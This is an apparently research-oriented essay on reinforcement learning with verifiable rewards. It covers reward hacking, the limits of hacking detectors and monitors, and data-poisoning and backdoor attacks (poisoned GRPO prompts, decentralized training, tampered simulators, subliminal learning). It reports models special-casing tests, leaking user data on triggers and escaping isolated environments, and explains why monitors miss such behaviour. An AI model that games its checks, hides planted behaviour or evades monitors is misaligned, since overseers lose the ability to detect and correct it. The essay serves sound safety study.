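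One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5 and cannot go below 0, so total utility, the sum of the four, is 20. A system told to maximize only revenue and engagement quality would raise each to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to 0. Its objective would rise from 10 to 14.1, but total utility would fall to 14.1.

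Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a low value for an unmentioned attribute is not always a disaster. Their second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimizing any incomplete objective to eventually push utility below any given level, provided that the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that gains in some attributes cannot make up for unlimited losses in another.

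An RLVR run rarely fits this model exactly. Training stops after a limited number of steps, the policy tends to stay near its starting point, and some unstated requirements can be met without reducing the rewarded property. The theorem is most useful where the rewarded property and an unstated requirement trade off. For instance, the medical model trained on rubrics gave more complete but much less concise answers, and it is hard to add material to an answer while keeping it short.

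Adding every missing attribute to the objective may not solve the problem, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They respond to Neth's objection that the earlier model considered only objectives that leave something out. In their version, the objective increases with every attribute the person cares about but may weight those attributes differently than the person does. For example, an agent running a restaurant might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives enough weight to the number of meals, it will buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

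Their theorem covers worlds with bounded attributes and concerns the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the person values any of these states at some low level η or below, then some objective that includes every attribute still drives the person's expected utility to η or below as optimization gets stronger. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Moving a requirement from U into S therefore helps a developer only if the requirement also gets a sensible weight.

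### Rewards that ignore everything

A random reward doesn't depend on any feature of a response, so it is an extreme test of what training does to behavior the reward ignores. If a coin flip decides each reward, all responses have the same expected reward. The exponential factor in π* then cancels and the best policy is the starting policy, so in theory training should change nothing.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding right answers raised it by 29.1 points. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test.

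Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012, so tokens the model already favors have more room to increase. They argue that clipping can therefore amplify habits from earlier training even when the reward contains no information. In this Qwen model, one such habit was reasoning in the style of code, which happened to work well on these problems.

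*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) agrees that clipping favors likely tokens but disagrees about what this brought out in the model. It argues that the model had already seen the test problems and that training helped it recall the answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards produced no meaningful improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and reports that some of the model's internal layers trigger a switch from reasoning to recall.

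A third explanation is that strong models can improve under random rewards for other reasons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines whether clipping provides a meaningful learning signal. According to Gupta and Joshi, proponents of this explanation calculate that clipping's effect is too small to provide one, and they also find gains in models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

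For behavior a verifier ignores, the size of the change matters more than its cause. Whether the model wrote more code-like reasoning or recalled more answers, its behavior shifted substantially in a direction the reward did not favor. The shift helped on the benchmark, but rewards assigned by coin flip do not favor helpful habits over harmful ones. The result is clearest for one family of models on one old test, so it shows that such shifts can happen but provides little evidence of how common they are.

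### Mixed languages

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in a full-scale run with rewards for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The company wrote in its 2025 report on the R1 models that R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning increased language mixing. Longer reasoning alone could make mixing more visible, because it gives the model more chances to switch languages. To isolate the effect of training, we would need to know how often the starting model mixed languages in equally long reasoning, and how often it did so in right and wrong answers.

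When DeepSeek added a reward for using the intended language, the model's performance fell slightly. Switching languages may sometimes have helped the model reach the right answer, in which case the answer checker was indirectly rewarding the switching. But the extra reward could have interfered with learning in some other way, so the drop does not prove that switching was useful.

### Perfect labels and more cheating

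An experiment from 2025 shows that a model can learn to cheat from responses in which it did not cheat. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with a few tests, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a function with a special case for the wrong one. The researchers told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its responses.

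The researchers then removed cheating from the training data. They sampled up to ten responses per problem to find honest ones, filtered the results with a language-model judge, and inspected the data by hand. That left 146 samples, all with honest final answers. They fine-tuned the model on these samples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems from the same collection, the model special-cased its answers more often than before. When they kept the instruction in the training data, cheating decreased.

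Training on the same kind of data, written by GPT-4o-mini, also increased cheating in GPT-4o, but it decreased cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before this training. In every model, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. Half of the samples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. One sample contained reasoning about working around the incorrect expectations, followed by a decision to implement the correct logic first. If S is "the final answer has no special case for a test", all 146 samples satisfied S, and their reasoning was not scored.

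The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every token of a sample, including its reasoning. The samples came from a model that had been told to cheat if necessary, so they contained more talk about tests than it would have produced without that instruction. The result on preserved odds does not apply here because it concerns a policy that learns from its own responses to the same prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correct labels on final answers do not control everything a model learns from the samples, but weaker evidence about RLVR.

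When the researchers published the work online, one reader objected that filtering might have left mainly problems where cheating was unnatural. The researchers replied that, with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest answer even where cheating was common. Another reader questioned the language-model judge. The researchers had found two or three special-cased answers that it missed, and had removed them. The researchers also claimed that their method, using only honest answers, produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that all cheated. A reader called this comparison misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction that encouraged cheating, so it may have just taught the model to follow instructions. Others found the result unsurprising because developers already use a similar technique to make a model behave as if it had received a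 particular prompt.

The most useful missing test would be training on the final answers alone. If cheating still increased, something in the programs themselves would have to be the cause. If it did not, the reasoning would be responsible. The transfer to GPT-4o suggests the effect does not depend entirely on hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also said their method was almost certainly not why leading models of the time cheated on tests.

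## Why do reward-hacking detectors miss behavior the verifier ignores?

A reward-hacking detector checks whether a model gained reward without meeting the stated property. The 60 copiers in the sorting task did meet it, so a perfect detector would pass them all. But real detectors rely on indirect evidence, some of which could reveal copying. Developers compare verifiers, test them with difficult inputs, study reward curves, measure how much reasoning a model needs, or have another model read the responses. Copying doesn't affect a correct verifier's verdicts, so analyzing those verdicts can't reveal it. A monitor that reads the program could flag the file-writing line, but developers usually haven't instructed it to do so.

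### Running a stricter check

The most direct method is to run a stricter check on the same responses and see how far the acceptance rate falls. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, has some tests that agents can see and others that are held out. Weak and strong models alike scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. On the held-out tests, scores dropped sharply for weaker models and somewhat even for the strongest.

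A program can fail stricter tests because of an ordinary bug, so a drop on those tests does not prove that a model cheated. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and measured hacking as the difference between the rewards from an exploitable verifier and a secure one. In one training run, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the thin tests missed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a second check to avoid counting such bugs as hacks. Its models see up to three tests per problem, and a program that passes those but fails the hidden ones counts as a hack only if a monitor also finds copied test values or fixed return values in the code.

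In the sorting task, switching from the three tests to the exact verifier lowers acceptance by 10 percentage points, but the copiers pass both checks, so they don't contribute to that drop. If the developer had trained against one exact verifier and used another as the stricter check, acceptance would not have dropped.

The same holds for any number of correct verifiers. If V_1 and V_2 are both correct, then for every prompt x and response y,

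V_1(x, y) = S(x, y) = V_2(x, y),

so they never disagree. A single disagreement therefore proves that at least one of them is wrong about S. Agreement proves much less, because two verifiers can share a mistake, and it provides no information about U. A check that rejected the copiers would disagree with the exact verifier, but only because it was checking a different property.

### Fuzzing the verifier

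A developer can also test the verifier before training any model by using fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many awkward inputs to find the ones it mishandles. Ray generated altered responses, labeled each one right or wrong in advance, and ran them through deliberately buggy verifiers and stricter versions of them. The buggy verifiers accepted 83.2% of the wrong mathematical answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs. The stricter ones accepted none. A search that used only the rewards found an exploit in the buggy mathematics verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials.

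Fuzzing measures the share of wrong responses that a verifier accepts. For the exact sorting verifier, that share is 0 out of 800. Suppose a fuzzer took a correct sorting function and added a line that writes the list to a file. The function would still sort, so its label would still be "correct", and accepting it would count as a correct decision by the verifier.

Fuzzing can expose a neglected requirement if someone has written that requirement into the labels. When Ray tested math-verify, an open-source answer checker, it accepted 10 of 60 responses labeled "wrong". All 10 contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer in the way Ray's reference verifier required. Ray describes this as a mismatch between two standards for what counts as an answer. A developer could expose copying the same way by labeling as wrong every function that writes a file, but would have to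 think of file writing first.

### Reading the reward curve

Other detectors look for suspicious patterns in the logs of a training run. To test them, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created runs in which they could tell when hacking began. One language-model judge scored the quality of each response. Another gave a bonus when the response contained a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The training reward was

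quality score + 0.5 × bonus.

Because the researchers logged the two parts separately, they could see the gap between reward and quality grow. They dated the start of hacking to the step when this gap had passed a threshold and the chosen feature had become common among high-scoring responses. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

They then tested whether several detectors could find the starting step from logs without the quality score. The best was a language-model agent that compared responses from early and late in training. Its errors over the six runs totaled 120 steps, 82 of them in a single run. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

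The reward curve alone is poor evidence even of ordinary hacking. Two of the training runs by Arunkumar and colleagues would have looked successful to a developer who saw only the rewards. In one, they used the verifier that rewarded padded explanations, and the reward ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell. In the other, their decision-only verifier gave the maximum reward of 1 almost from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

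With a correct verifier, the reward equals S for every response, so there is never a gap between them. In the sorting task, copying could nearly triple, as calculated earlier, while the reward curve looked like that of a model learning to sort.

More sophisticated statistics would not help. Suppose a log contains n independent draws, each consisting of a prompt x_i and a verdict v_i. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x and p_x the policy's acceptance rate on it. The probability of the whole log is

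Π D(x_i) · p_{x_i}^{v_i} · (1 − p_{x_i})^{1 − v_i},

with the product running over all n draws. The policy affects this expression only through its acceptance rates. If two policies have the same acceptance rate on every prompt, they produce the same joint distribution of prompts and verdicts. Every possible log is then equally likely under both, and any statistic computed from the log has the same distribution under both.

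Suppose one policy sorts correctly 20% of the time and copies the data in 30% of those cases, while another also sorts correctly 20% of the time but never copies. A detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of logs from the clean policy will also flag exactly 5% of logs from the copying one. The same holds for a series of checkpoints if the two policies' acceptance rates match at each one. Adding verdicts from other correct verifiers does not help the detector, because each would equal v_i.

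This proof covers only detectors that use prompts and verdicts. The agent in the experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues also read the responses, so it could have noticed file-writing lines becoming more common. It might have reported them as an exploit, since the exact verifier accepts 60% of the functions that write files and only about 16% of the others. That diagnosis would be wrong, because a function would keep its reward without the line, but the report would still bring the copying to the developer's attention.

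### Measuring reasoning effort

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method for detecting reward hacking based on the idea that cheating is often easier than doing the task. TRACE cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and scores the answers with the training reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. A model that uses a shortcut can earn the reward almost at once, so its score is high, whereas a model that needs its reasoning earns little until near the end and scores low. The method classifies a response as hacking if its score is higher than the average for the model before training.

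In one experiment, the researchers put the right answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. TRACE detected responses that relied on this answer with an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while a language model that read the full reasoning scored about 0.7. (F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flagged responses that were hacks, and 1 is perfect.) In a similar programming experiment, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1.

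In the leaked-answer experiment, a hacking detector also found behavior that a correct verifier ignores. The final answers were right, so the verifier was correct to accept them if S is "the final answer is right". TRACE could detect the behavior because the reward depended on it. The researchers counted a response as a hack only if the model failed when they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one.

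The copiers would not count as hacks by that standard, since they keep their reward when the file-writing line is removed. Their TRACE scores should also look ordinary, because a model that copies data still has to work out how to sort. The score could rise slightly if the model finished planning the sort after 80% of its reasoning and spent the rest planning the file, because an answer forced at the 80% mark would already earn the reward. But reasoning that ended with plans for comments or variable names would have the same effect, so if TRACE flagged a copier, it would be mostly by chance. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn of a similar problem with models that keep reasoning after they know the answer.

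### Monitors that read the response

A monitor here is a model that reads another model's reasoning and actions. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI reported that such a monitor could catch models planning to subvert tests, sometimes because they wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning. The proof about prompts and verdicts doesn't apply to this kind of monitor. In the sorting task, it could read the file-writing line in the program.

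The monitor's instructions affect whether it flags that line. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compares two prompts for a monitor of agents that process orders. One prompt tells the monitor to count only two actions as manipulation, one of which is removing orders that the task had listed. The other covers any action that raises the visible score without real progress on the task. A monitor that correctly followed this broader prompt would still pass all 60 copiers, because they made real progress and copying did not raise their score. If the prompt asked whether the function did anything the task had not requested, the same monitor could flag all 60.

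Monitors can also learn this blind spot from their training labels. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model to recognize hacking in records of agents working in a computer terminal. It caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 71% for a much more expensive language-model judge. Three yes-or-no labels on each training record showed whether the agent received a reward, whether it got the reward through an exploit, and whether someone had told it to hack. The training objective placed two records closer together the more labels they shared.

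A copier would have the labels yes, no and no, the same as an honest success. The objective would therefore train the detector to put zero distance between a copier and a clean sorting function, and so to ignore the difference between them. A detector seldom learns such an objective perfectly, so some difference might remain, but the detector would not have been trained to report it.

A more capable monitor would not necessarily fix the problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitors of written reasoning failed mainly by missing hacks. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two detection scores, each with a maximum of 1, by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12. On one task, where the reward favored answers that seemed to come from a particular model, the stronger monitor detected no more hacks than the weak one because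 the reasoning rarely mentioned that preference. The copiers' code, by contrast, shows the behavior even if their reasoning never mentions it. A stronger monitor might therefore warn about the file unprompted, but a developer who counts only the answers to a question about cheating would miss the warning.

### What the training record cannot reveal

The second verifier and the fuzzing labels supply outside information about S. Without such information, a developer cannot be sure of detecting even ordinary false acceptances. Moya and colleagues prove this for a training record that includes every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The record leaves out only independent information about which accepted responses are correct.

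The proofs compare different possibilities for which responses are correct. Let R(x, y) be the verifier's verdict on response y to prompt x, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. The proofs assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so any c with c(x, y) ≤ R(x, y) is compatible with the verdicts.

The first result, Proposition 4.1, is that over many random runs, a detector that reads the training record detects false acceptances at the same rate as it raises false alarms. The proof compares two training runs with the same starting model, verifier and random choices. In one, every accepted response is correct, while in the other, some are false acceptances. Both runs sample the same first response, receive the same reward and make the same update, so every later step is also identical. Since the two records match,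 the detector must give the same result for both.

Proposition 4.2 concerns identification, and it holds even if the developer knows that false acceptances exist. Take any compatible assignment c_1 under which the policy produces both correct responses and false acceptances, and define

c_2(x, y) = R(x, y) − c_1(x, y).

For the three-test sorting verifier, suppose the assignment c_1 labels the 200 real sorting functions correct and the 100 hard-coded programs wrong, and c_2 reverses those labels. The training record is the same under both, so a monitor makes the same prediction about any given program. That prediction is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so the two error probabilities add up to 1 and at least one is 1/2 or more.

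Proposition 4.3 extends this to removal. Let p_G be the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of a false acceptance. A developer wants a training update that lowers p_H without lowering p_G. Under c_2 the two groups swap, so the same update would have to lower p_G without lowering p_H. No update can do both, and the developer can't tell from the record which one is needed.

Penalties that use only the policy and the verifier have the same limitation. A KL penalty restricts how far the probability of false acceptances can move from its value under the reference model, but not whether it rises or falls. If the divergence is K, the change is at most √(K/2). This bound can be very weak. In the sorting task, the policy that always sorts had a divergence of about 1.61 from the starting policy, which permits a change of up to 0.90 in the probability of any behavior.

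Anyone who knows what sorting means can read a program with three stored answers and see that it doesn't sort. But the proofs allow any compatible assignment, including ones that ignore the meaning of the prompt, even when the prompt contains the word "sort". Moya and colleagues say explicitly that knowledge of the task can rule out some assignments, and that a monitor can succeed in a particular case. They prove only that no method using the record alone can guarantee success for every compatible assignment.

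### Which label does an audit need?

An audit provides the missing information, which is whether a particular accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training while it runs. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises acceptance fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of the audited false acceptances fastest. The simplest correction would be to push against h, but this can also reduce correct responses, because the two groups depend on the same parameters. This happened at first in one of their small experiments.

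Their method therefore removes the part of h that lies along g. At each moment it adds

u = −λ · (h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g)

to the ordinary training update, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The vector u is perpendicular to g, so for a very small step it doesn't change the acceptance rate. Acceptance is the sum of p_G and p_H, which means that whatever the correction takes from false acceptances it adds to correct responses. For p_H actually to fall, the correction must outweigh the push toward false acceptances from ordinary training. Their theorem assumes that audits cover every false acceptance the policy produces. Partial audits can also work if they push in roughly the right direction.

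The researchers tested the method on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct. Auditing only a random quarter of them still gave 95.2%. The task was artificial, and the researchers had first trained the model on a mixture that included many false acceptances. The audit labels also had no errors, which developers can seldom count on.

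In the sorting task, the result depends on what the auditor checks. Under the exact verifier, an auditor who checks whether each accepted function sorts will label all 200 correct. The audit then finds no false acceptances, so h is zero and the correction changes nothing. Because the labels match the verdicts, the argument behind Proposition 4.1 applies again, with copying in place of false acceptance. The record would be the same whether or not the developer objected to copying.

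An auditor who checks for file writing would get a different result, because about 97% of random samples of ten accepted functions would contain at least one copier. The auditor's labels could also be used for the correction, since the derivation of u requires only that the unwanted responses be among the accepted ones. This is an inference, as Moya and colleagues apply the correction only to verifier errors. An independent label for S can expose verifier exploitation, but exposing harmful unconstrained behavior requires a label for the requirement that the response broke. In the rubric study, the judges who compared medical answers without the rubric provided a rough label of this kind.

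An experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model shows the difference. The researchers trained the model on programming problems but left a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. Without a safeguard, the trained model exploited the loophole in about 79% of responses. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the test function. If S is "the program solves the problem", those responses satisfied S, so the replacement was unnecessary.

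The researchers then used the full set of tests to identify every response that had earned its reward only through the loophole, and excluded those responses from training. This filter detected exploitation perfectly on those tests and reduced it to 0.9%. But attempts to replace the test function continued and increased, because the filter kept correct solutions that included such attempts. Subtracting reward from the exploiting responses, instead of excluding them, reduced exploitation to roughly zero and largely avoided this increase. A label for S can therefore suppress a related behavior indirectly. This seems to have worked here because the two behaviors were so similar, whereas hard-coding answers and copying a user's data are not similar in this way.

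### Invisible, or not asked about?

A detector that uses only prompts and the verdicts of correct verifiers cannot, even in principle, detect behavior the verifiers ignore. A monitor that reads responses can detect such behavior, but it is usually limited by the question it is given, which a developer can change.

OpenAI's monitors check for more than cheating. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, as of October 2026 a reviewing model checks an agent's reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Copying a user's data could count as an unauthorized action even though it earns no reward. Diario TI's report *OpenAI* describes a case from September in which a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, which they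 could do without knowing whether the model's answers were right.

A broad question still leaves gaps. Someone has to decide which actions count as unauthorized, and a file that is harmless in one program may be a leak in another. The first layer of OpenAI's system consists of small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether these classifiers detect unknown kinds of misbehavior, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Monitors also have to be running to catch anything, and OpenAI had no such monitors active during the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. When OpenAI later replayed the agents' behavior, its current monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment.

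Changing what a monitor looks for does not help it catch behavior that never occurs during training. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every possible environment. It tracks signs of misbehavior throughout reinforcement learning, but it can see only those that appear in situations included in training. For the policy that copies data only when a prompt mentions payroll, a monitor looking for file writing would correctly report none throughout training, because no training prompt mentions payroll.

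## How can poisoned training data satisfy every check?

Suppose two attackers can each secretly add some training data for the model that writes sorting functions. One teaches the model to hard-code the answers to the three known tests, which earns reward only because the verifier is flawed. The other teaches it to copy the user's list to a file, which doesn't affect the reward. As long as the three tests set the reward, both behaviors can persist through training.

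If the developer switches to the exact verifier, hard-coded programs stop earning reward. At the penalty strength that brought acceptance to 90% in the earlier calculation (β = 0.28), training would cut the odds of a hard-coded program relative to a function that sorts by a factor of about 36. It would not change the odds of a copying function relative to a clean one. The attacker who relied on the verifier's error also risks discovery whenever two verifiers disagree. Planted copying affects neither the verdict nor the reward, so further checks of sorting would not expose or remove it.

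Poisoned training data can satisfy every check only if the planted behavior does not interfere with the property the verifier checks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to plant two behaviors in web-browsing agents. Agents that learned to leak the user's goal did so in more than 90% of tasks with the trigger, and still completed 14% to 16% of them. Agents that learned to go to the attacker's website did so in 69% of tasks but completed only 5%. A developer who tracked task completion on inputs with the trigger could notice the website visits but would probably miss the leaks.

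### From poisoned ratings to poisoned prompts

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning for language models targeted the reward. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr studied poisoned human feedback, in which an attacker corrupts the ratings that a reward model learns from. The reward model then favors harmful responses when a secret word appears, and the language model learns to give them. This attack required many corrupted ratings; *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that corrupting less than about 5% of all ratings did not produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request.

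RLVR has no preference ratings to corrupt, so *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO "essentially robust" to poisoned preference data. That claim is correct, but it covers only preference data, and an attacker may also be able to contribute prompts.

Guo, Shi and colleagues tested this with GRPO in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), leaving the verifier unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems plus 200 poisoned prompts. For comparison, they trained the same model on the mathematics problems alone.

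| | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output with the trigger | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Mathematics accuracy | 61.1 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Safety score without the trigger | 35.0 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

A developer who looked only at the last two rows would have no reason to prefer the clean model. The training reward also followed its usual course. Across five models and three kinds of task (mathematics, science and programming), harmful output when the trigger was present averaged 69% after poisoned training and 15% after clean training.

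The 13.9% figure probably understates the starting point, because it looks like a rate without the trigger. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the original model gave harmful output 14.0% of the time on average without the trigger and 23.5% with it, so the trigger evidently weakens the model's safeguards somewhat even before training. The poisoned model reached 65.2% with the trigger on the same benchmarks. Training still accounts for most of the increase, but its contribution is closer to 42 percentage points than 53.

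### Right answers tied to harmful content

The verifier in this experiment checked whether the answer to a problem was right, and the attack could work without any verifier mistakes. The poisoned prompts combined a problem with a harmful request so that right answers tended to come with harmful content. When the model refused the request, it usually left the problem unanswered too, so the verifier correctly rejected the response.

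The verifier in Guo and colleagues' attack rewarded only correct answers. Harmful content increased because it appeared in the same responses as the correct answers, and GRPO reinforces every token of an accepted response. Guo and colleagues describe the attack as rewarding harmful responses and penalizing refusals, which accurately describes its effect.

The removal check confirms that this is unconstrained behavior, because deleting the harmful text from an accepted response and keeping the answer leaves the reward at 1. A model that declined the harmful request but still solved the problem would also earn full reward. The attack therefore depends on such responses being rare on the poisoned prompts, since the reward would do much less to change a model that often gave them.

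The behavior spread well beyond the training tasks. On two benchmarks of harmful agent actions and harmful code, a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful output rose from 21.7% to 81.9%. Guo and colleagues also attacked a small reasoning model, partly to see whether longer reasoning would help it disregard the trigger. Longer reasoning did not help, as the rate of harmful output was 83% for the shortest chains of reasoning and 87% for the longest.

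They compared this route with supervised fine-tuning, which needed less poisoned data. About 50 supervised examples produced nearly as much harmful output on familiar requests as 200 prompts did in RLVR (67.4% and 68.9%). But fine-tuning did more harm to the model's safety and general performance when the trigger was absent. With 200 examples, the safety score without the trigger fell from 33.6 to 25.5 after fine-tuning and to 32.1 after RLVR. Average performance on general benchmarks fell by about 3 points after fine-tuning and 0.1 after RLVR. An attacker who used reinforcement learning would need more poisoned data but would leave fewer signs in ordinary tests.

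### When the attacker writes the responses

In ordinary RLVR, an attacker who contributes prompts still has to wait for the policy to produce the desired behavior. In decentralized training, an attacker can supply that behavior directly, because participants generate responses on their own computers and every participant's model learns from the shared pool. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) had a quarter of the participants submit responses that contained planted material but still earned full reward.

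In one experiment, an attacker planted a harmless phrase in the reasoning of otherwise correct mathematics solutions. After about 40 training steps, the honest participants' models included it in nearly all of their responses. In another, the solutions contained a false equation, and the models used it in about 90% of the cases where it could have come up. In a programming version, more than half of the honest models' programs came to rely on outside code that an attacker could control. Blagoev and colleagues also trace the problem to GRPO's use of one score for the whole response.

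These behaviors had no trigger, so they were poison but not backdoors. When all participants answered the same prompts, the attack failed if only a very small share of them were malicious. When each participant chose its own prompts, the attack was much harder to dilute because an attacker controlled every response in a group.

In one version of the attack, the malicious participants submitted the longest correct solutions they could get, with nothing false or dangerous in them, and the honest models' responses more than doubled in length. Filters that blocked the planted phrase could not stop this, because an attacker's long correct solution looks like any other. The developer presumably had an unstated requirement that responses not waste computing time, but how long is too long depends on the problem.

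### A backdoor that training never visits

Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor from an earlier training stage can survive reinforcement learning on clean tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on data that was 5% poisoned, their retail customer service agent leaked customer information in 99.7% of tasks with the trigger. They then trained it with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. After three passes through the tasks, its success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but it still leaked information in 99.6% of tasks with the trigger.

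Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a reward based only on outcomes does not penalize such behavior if the agent can still complete the task. The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment did not really test it. The trigger never appeared in those 200 tasks, so even a verifier that rejected every leak would have had nothing to reject. The leak was confined to unvisited inputs. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, however, the trigger was in the training prompts, and the harmful content was an unscored feature of responses the verifier checked.

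### Backdoors from a tampered simulator

An attacker can make even a correct reward favor the planted behavior by changing the environment in which the model trains. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, using reinforcement learning on video games and robots, not language models. Their attacker supplies the simulator but can't see or alter the rewards, which the developer computes separately, based on what happens in the simulator.

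The idea rests on an assumption that holds for almost any useful task, namely that acting at random is a bad strategy. Let V^π(s) be the total reward an agent can expect from state s if it follows policy π, and let Q^π(s, a) be the total if it takes action a first. The assumption says roughly that, for any sensible policy,

V^π(s) > E[Q^π(s, a)], with a drawn uniformly at random.

When the trigger appears, an agent that takes the attacker's chosen action can continue normally, so it expects the left side. An agent that does anything else temporarily loses control of its actions, so it expects something like the right side. The attacker's chosen action is therefore better whenever the trigger appears, whatever the task.

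Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present, and is also optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent. So the better the training works, the more reliable the backdoor should be, and there is no loss of ordinary performance to reveal it.

The experiments came close to this. On three simulated control tasks, the agents took the chosen action 92% to 99% of the time when the trigger was present, though it appeared in only 1% of training steps. Their ordinary returns ranged from about 6% lower to 11% higher than those of clean agents. On four Atari games, agents did so at least 98% of the time when the trigger was present. The researchers also transferred poisoned policies to two physical robots. One drove safely through an intersection without the trigger and crashed when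 it was present.

This method differs somewhat from the copying attacker's because the reward within the tampered simulator does depend on the planted behavior. An agent that stopped taking the chosen action would earn less reward. But the fault is in the simulator, since the reward function correctly scores what happens there and a more accurate one would produce the same backdoor. Language-model agents also train in simulated environments, some from outside suppliers, but it is not known whether the method would work on them.

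### Traits that pass through a filter

In the attacks so far, someone who read the right material could see the planted behavior, but in some cases of subliminal learning even that is impossible. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, using supervised fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, continues sequences of random numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything other than numbers or has the wrong format. A "student" model then trains on what is left and sometimes acquires the same trait.

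If S is "the response is a list of numbers in the required format", the filter is a correct verifier because it accepts only such lists, none of which mentions a cat. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with filtered code and reasoning traces, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested a stricter property, that a paraphrase means the same as the original sentence. Paraphrases that passed strict fidelity checks still raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points when the sentences contradicted the preference.

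None of this requires an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it. Clarke and colleagues report that *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from simple preferences to learned skills, backdoors and a tendency to hack.

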